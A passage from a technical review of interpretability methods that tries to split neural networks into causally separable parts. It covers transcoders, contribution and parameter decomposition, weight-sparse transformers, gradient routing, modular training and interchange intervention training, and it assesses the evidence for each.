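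These scores measure a circuit's effect on its own task, so they can't show whether changing a feature affects other behaviour. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from text, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A human judge then picked out the features unrelated to profession, and ablating them improved how well the classifier generalised. The ablation therefore weakened the gender signal and left enough of the profession signal for the classifier to use, even though the two couldn't be distinguished from the training data.

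### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a network's internal state but not how the network computes it. A transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for an MLP block. It takes the block's input and approximates the block's output using a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several layers. Researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to build attribution graphs, which trace how strongly the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

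To make the influences on a feature add up, the Anthropic researchers froze the attention patterns, so every head attends to the same tokens with the same weights as in the original run. They also added error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. With frozen patterns, a graph can show which information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so such a graph would omit their main effect. The influences therefore add up partly because the method holds the interacting parts fixed.

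Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a transcoder could reproduce a block's outputs by other means, because it has a different architecture and can represent computations that the block cannot. They also point out that attribution graphs, including their own, cannot compute the model's output. A graph shows how strongly one node influences another on one prompt, but not the function that relates them, so it doesn't predict what happens when two of a node's inputs both change.

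### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

A neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer, or can lower the answer's score. If a neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation lowers the score by 2, it contributes −6. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on activations. Their method, CODEC, finds "modes", which are groups of neurons whose contributions tend to occur together. It calculates contributions with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps so that the contributions add up to the score.

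CODEC was tested on ResNet-50, an image classifier whose channels each apply one filter across the whole image. For the class "black widow", ablating 2 percent of channels, chosen through the two modes most correlated with the class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 image classes, modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations, and needed fewer ablations to eliminate a class.

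This is direct evidence of selective intervention, though the interventions were on groups of channels in an image model. In a vision transformer, contribution modes again did better than activation modes, but ablation was less effective than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues had not yet used the method to explain a language model's behaviour.

Contributions also hide interactions, as Shapley values do. If the output is A × B and both neurons rise from 0 to 1, integrated gradients give each neuron a contribution of 0.5, even though raising only one of them would leave the output at 0.

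### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how important every part is, keeps the top few, and trains the parts so that those few reproduce the network's output. It also favours simple parts. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that every part in this method takes as much memory as the whole network, that the result depends heavily on how many parts the user chooses to keep, and that gradients often misjudge importance.

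Their stochastic version instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix reads the input along one direction and writes to the output along one direction. The matrix that stores three features in two neurons, for example, splits into three such parts:

```
1.00  -0.50  -0.50     1  0  0     0  -0.50  0     0  0  -0.50
0.00   0.87  -0.87  =  0  0  0  +  0   0.87  0  +  0  0  -0.87
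```

When only feature 1 is present, the second and third parts receive zero as input, so removing either or both leaves the hidden state unchanged, even though the directions they write to overlap with feature 1's. But when features 1 and 2 occur together, removing the second part raises the reading of feature 1 from 0.5 to 1. Splitting the weights therefore removes interference from absent features, but features that are present together still interfere with each other.

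The method has to learn the parts and their importance at the same time. Each training step works as follows:

1. An auxiliary network predicts the importance *g* of every part on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential).
2. The method multiplies each part by a random number between *g* and 1.
3. It runs the network with these scaled parts and penalises any difference from the original output.
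4. It also penalises high values of *g*, and any gap between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

An essential part always stays at full strength, while a removable part can take any strength from 0 to 1, whatever happens to the others. This builds joint ablation into the definition of a part. Suppose one part adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together would wrongly classify them as unimportant. Randomly scaling them, for example by 0.9 and 0.2, changes the score by 1.4, so the method has to treat them as important.

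Redundant parts cannot all count as removable either. If the output is max(A, B) and both heads are on, removing both changes the output, so one has to count as essential, though nothing determines which. The same reasoning applies to the network that needs two of its three heads.

The definition guarantees less about the essential parts. Because they stay at full strength during training, they can interact in any way, as the two heads in A × B do.

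### Toy models with known parts

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the stochastic method on networks whose correct decomposition they could work out in advance. One network stored five features in two dimensions. The method used five of its 20 available parts and left the other 15 close to zero. The five matched the original weights almost perfectly in direction, and their average length was 0.993 times the original. The attribution-based method had shrunk the parts to about 0.9 times their original length. The stochastic method did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

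In a harder test, a network had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method split the input weights into 100 parts, one for each function, but treated the output weights as a single block. The attribution-based method had split the same output weights into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the single block more accurate and blame the earlier result on a badly chosen setting. However, they didn't know beforehand which answer was right, so this test can't show which method to trust, and it again raises the question of whether a network has one true decomposition.

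Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use another method to find parts in weight space. For each input, they calculate a gradient that describes how changing the weights would move the output towards or away from the output for another, randomly chosen input. They then learn a set of weight directions, a few of which can approximate each gradient. On the network with five features in two dimensions, the method found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19 percent that they link to interference.

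In a test of how selective the directions were, moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output on inputs that contained its feature. It also slightly changed the output on inputs whose features interfered with that feature. The directions are therefore nearly separate where the features are, and the remaining overlap comes from superposition in the network itself.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

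In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues, in work led by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model for the first time. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to and from vectors, into rank-one parts. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 parts allowed, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

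The new method still scales the removable parts at random, but it also searches for the combination of strengths that damages the output most and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The table shows the prediction error on new text under conditions less damaging than this worst case. The last column shows how far through its original training, as a percentage, the model was when it reached the same error.

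| Weights used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Removable parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Small increases in error can thus correspond to a large loss of what the model learned. The decomposition is also robust only against a weak adversary. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, compared with 67.2 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. Some combinations of supposedly removable parts therefore strongly affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many idle parts, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is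 enough.

The parts also suggest that attention heads are poor units for some behaviours. In the second layer, one part of the weights that determine what a token attends to had sizeable values in several heads. Ablating it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other part of these weights made no visible difference. Studying a single previous-token head would therefore have revealed only a piece of this mechanism.

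### Changing one or two parts

The report on this model includes an experiment that ablates two important MLP parts separately and together, which lets us calculate their interaction. Given the text `<u,v`, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket. Ablating one part lowers this to 0.158, ablating the other lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046.

In probability, the separate losses add up to 0.693, far more than the joint loss of 0.501. But probabilities can't fall below zero, which distorts the comparison. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of the bracket divided by the probability of anything else), the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32. They add up to 3.19, within about 1 percent of the joint loss of 3.22. These two parts are therefore close to causally separable on that scale, although the result covers only one pair on one prompt.

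After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six parts switched on, the probability rises to 0.895, so these six would easily pass a test that ablates everything else at once. But when Bushnaq and colleagues used a brief adversarial search to choose the strengths of the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a circuit of 150 parts, selected to withstand such searches, it was still 0.443. The six parts can produce the answer in isolation, but they don't suppress other pathways that favour different words.

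To test an edit for side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one part that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them with "o". They compared this with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the same weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA changed other predictions less than the manual edit did, both in nearby text and elsewhere. With ten, it changed them less only in nearby text. They acknowledge that they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have parts devoted to them, so typical edits may have larger side effects.

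### Splitting, tuning and cost

A larger autoencoder or transcoder often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The number of parts therefore depends on how many features the researchers allow as well as on the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, nearly all the additional features became active. But the number of active parts in their parameter decomposition stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they increased its capacity eightfold. The decomposition's random scaling discourages splitting because it would partly switch on the unused copies of a part and spoil the output.

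Some parts still seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was positive or negative. The researchers added a penalty on frequently used parts to discourage this, but are not confident it is the best choice.

Results also depend on other settings. In the toy network with 100 functions, too small a penalty on importance made several parts respond to one feature, while too large a one split the single block of output weights into about one part per feature. When researchers don't know the right answer, they have only indirect signs, such as reconstruction error, for choosing a setting. CODEC was fairly stable across its settings, as long as its dictionary was larger than the number of channels and its threshold was not too high.

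Rank-one parts need much less memory than the attribution-based method's full-sized parts, but a model with 67 million parameters is still tiny by current standards. The decomposition also requires training another network to predict importance and repeatedly searching for harmful ablations.

Whether parameter decomposition outperforms transcoders depends on how each is trained. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks, parameter decomposition increased prediction error less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. But they had trained it to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. With matched training objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage, though it was more robust when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained on. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary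 transcoders.

All of these results on parameter decomposition come from the overlapping teams that developed the methods. The same researchers trained the transcoders they used for comparison, so a team with more experience with transcoders might get a stronger baseline.

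## Can a network be trained so that its parts separate?

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition describe a trained network in new units without changing how it computes. Other methods change the network itself, either by cutting a trained network into smaller ones or by altering training so that separate parts form from the start.

### Cutting up a trained classifier

Engineers can split a classifier with 14 classes into 14 smaller networks, one per class, and choose the class whose network gives the highest score. They usually check that the combined networks are as accurate on test data as the original. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that this check is too weak. If the original and the combined networks each get 95 of 100 inputs right but make their errors on different inputs, they have the same accuracy but disagree on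 ten inputs. They are most likely to disagree near a decision boundary, where a slight change to the input changes the answer, and overall accuracy gives such inputs little weight.

Lee and colleagues accept a decomposition only if it stays within three limits:

- On the fifth of inputs where the original's two highest scores are closest, the combined parts disagree with it at most 10 percent of the time.
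- No two parts have in common more than half of the units that either one uses.
- Each part leaves out at least 30 percent of the original's units.

To find the parts, they froze the weights and trained a mask over the neurons for each class, using extra inputs generated close to the boundaries between classes. They compared this with Wanda, a pruning method that chooses which weights to keep based on their size and their input activations. The table shows results for BERT-small, a language model trained to sort texts into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) or four (AG News).

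| Data and method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Within all limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, trained masks | 5.2% | 36% | yes |
| AG News, trained masks | 21.3% | 40% | no |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 99% | no |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole units | 38.0% | 99% | no |

The third row shows why overlap must be limited. Its parts reproduce the original's answers almost perfectly, but only because they are 14 nearly identical networks. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve the boundaries between their parts and image models often do not, but only one of their two language tests succeeded. All these models have only tens of millions of parameters.

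The overlap limit rules out near-copies but doesn't require specialised parts. Each mask kept half the units, and two random halves share a third of their combined units, so random masks would pass. Single parts can also be unreliable. On DBPedia-14, the worst part disagreed with the original on 51 percent of inputs near the boundary, though the other parts' scores made up for many such errors.

The 14 parts run as separate copies, so they can't affect one another. In the original network, several classes share the same neurons during a single run, and overwriting one neuron may change several classes' scores. A valid decomposition in this sense therefore doesn't show that the original network has causally separable parts.

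### Training with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

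The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node stayed at its average value. A node is a neuron or a single channel through which a head or an MLP block reads or writes. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely reduced performance on its task.

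The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to determine what to copy. Sparse wiring makes it easy to see how the two neurons interact, but it does not make them causally separable. The second neuron's contribution still depends on how strongly the head attends to the mark, much as in the A × B network.

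The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, of which the circuit uses nine. The others link to the rest of the network, so changing these components could affect other computations. A circuit for counting nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections.

The bracket circuit also passed a test that involved no ablation. The circuit measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one. The full, unpruned model made this error, as did similarly capable dense models. The circuit thus explains some of the intact network's behavior, as well as the behavior of what remains after everything else has been ablated.

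*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M. But it notes that a single weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Forcing more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits this readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. On harder tasks, concepts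 were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. Changing the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

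### Choosing where a network learns something

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. If the mask is 0 everywhere except in one region, only that region learns from the example. The mask doesn't affect the forward pass, so every region still contributes to every prediction.

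Their simplest network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty on large values. A second decoder, trained only on the last 16 numbers, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The last 16 numbers therefore held little information about the lower digits, which is stronger evidence of separation than a drop in performance would be.

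Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate what a language model with 28 million parameters learned from children's stories about forests and trees. They added neurons, routed selected words from these stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than training a new model without the labelled ones. When they labelled all of them, the model trained without these stories was the least able to regain the ability when retrained. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and routing more text increased this harm.

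"Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" attributes the method's advantage with partial labels to "absorption". Once a region has learned features from the labelled stories, it also helps to predict the unlabelled ones, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn those features. In a model with 303 million parameters, only the word "California" was routed to one entry of the residual stream, but that entry also came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

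The largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. Afterwards, they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and retrained it on two virology examples to see how easily its ability to predict virology text returned. The table shows the increase in prediction error compared with the model before deletion.

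| Text | After deletion | After fine-tuning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| General | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The deletion alone was not selective, since it harmed general text slightly more than virology. The damage became selective only after the remaining weights had adjusted, and by then most of the harm to virology had also disappeared. As in other experiments that retrain a network after ablation, the final result was measured on a changed network. It suggests that the region held knowledge of virology that the rest of the network could not quickly replace, but the region was not causally separate when Cloud and colleagues deleted it. Absorption may be part of the reason, because it encourages the rest of the network to depend on the region.

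The method is also sensitive to which data researchers route, where they route it, and how strong the masks are. This makes it hard to balance what a deletion removes against what it leaves intact.

### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide a layer's inputs and outputs into clusters and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. They define clusterability as

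*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

and train the network to minimise its prediction error minus λ*C*, where λ sets the strength of the reward. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each cluster contains one of each. If the weights inside the clusters are 3 and those between them are 1, then *C* is 18/20, or 0.9.

Ordinary training does not produce such clusters. When Golechha and colleagues searched an image classifier for the best division into two, *C* was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Adding the reward raised *C*, and a one-layer transformer learned to solve modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) with every component completely divided into clusters.

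Earlier work had used related penalties. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that its penalty made MLPs more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives neurons positions in space and penalizes longer connections more, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends that approach to reinforcement learning.

Golechha and colleagues tested their clusters by switching off one at a time, and by switching off all but one. In a classifier for small photographs with four clusters, one cluster could recognise deer by itself, and the network could hardly recognise them without it. If accuracy on deer is also low with every cluster off, this cluster makes about the same difference to that accuracy whether the others are on or off. This is close to causal separability under joint intervention, but it applies only to some classes,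 and accuracy can hide changes in the underlying scores. Circuits in an ordinary version of the classifier had 61 percent more parameters on average than those in the clustered version.

The evidence from GPT-2 small is weaker. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it with four clusters in its MLP blocks, then tested each cluster with the other three off and counted how many of the four failed on each text sample. All four failed on only about 1 percent of samples, compared with about 30 percent in a model fine-tuned without the reward. They interpret the results to mean that most samples need only one or two clusters. But if only one cluster fails on a sample, any of the other three is enough on its own. That suggests redundancy, as in the max(A, B) network, more than specialisation. The reward also applied only to the matrices leading into the MLP blocks, so signals from different clusters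 could still mix in the residual stream.

### Separate wiring and separate functions

A network can have separate wiring without separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two recurrent modules, each of which receives one handwritten digit. The network must name one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

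Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible links between the modules that actually exist. The usual measure of structural modularity is then

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

which is 0 when all the links exist and approaches 0.5 as they disappear. They measured specialisation by training a separate network to read each digit from each module, by ablating modules, and by checking which digit a module's activity followed.

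With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even when *Q* was above 0.4, where fewer than about 11 percent of the possible links between modules existed. A 2021 version, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used 100 neurons per module. Two of its three measures began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, or about 1 percent of the possible links, which still leaves about 100 links in each direction to carry one bit.

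Specialisation appeared under these conditions:

- **Separable inputs.** The two digits had to vary largely independently. If one digit usually revealed the other, the modules did not specialise.
- **Scarce resources.** When each module saw only its own digit, the number of links mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, their size mattered most, because they specialised only if one module was too small to recognise both digits.
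- **Suitable pathways.** Separate inputs strengthened specialisation, as did a narrow layer before the output. A shared output layer did better than making the modules compete to give the answer.

These results come from small networks on one kind of task, so the thresholds may not apply to language models. They still show that a high clusterability score is not enough to establish that clusters are causally separate. The two-by-two layer with *C* = 0.9 has as many connections between clusters as inside them, and even weak connections can carry a bit that determines the output.

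Within a single run, the modules were specialised until they began to communicate. With many links, specialisation then fell immediately, and it kept falling if the images were noisy, because each step brought new information worth exchanging. This fits Simon's first condition, because the modules are nearly independent over a short period but not over a longer one. It does not establish his second condition, that they influence each other only in aggregate.

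Another approach penalises shared information instead of shared wiring. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks with two groups of neurons, trained to remember two independent things. Without a penalty on information shared between the groups, neurons responded to a mixture of both things. With the penalty, the groups first took on different functions and later developed more separate wiring.

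### Training towards a chosen algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, a method for training a network to follow an algorithm chosen in advance. Researchers assign each variable of the algorithm to particular neurons. During training, they perform interchange interventions and adjust the weights to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

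For example, this training would correct the addition network that got every sum right but gave 13 instead of 12 after an interchange intervention. If the disagreement falls to zero for every base and source, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The researcher fixes the assignment before training, so she cannot get a match by choosing an elaborate map afterwards.

This method requires the researcher to already know a suitable algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that results also depend on which neurons stand for which variable. The *pyvene* (2024) software library includes an example of how to apply the training to one layer of GPT-2, but the example only demonstrates the software and doesn't show that the training works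 at that size.

Causal abstraction doesn't require separable parts, so this training produces them only if the chosen algorithm has them. The benefit is that researchers know in advance how the parts should interact.

Training on one copied variable at a time also leaves joint interventions untested. Suppose an algorithm adds three variables, and each matching group of neurons also carries a tag identifying the input it came from. The network adds correctly unless all three tags differ. An ordinary run contains one tag and a run with one copied variable contains two, so the network would match the algorithm throughout training. Copying two variables from two different sources would put three tags in one run and produce the error. *pyvene* can copy values from several sources into one run, so researchers can include these combinations in training or hold them out for testing.
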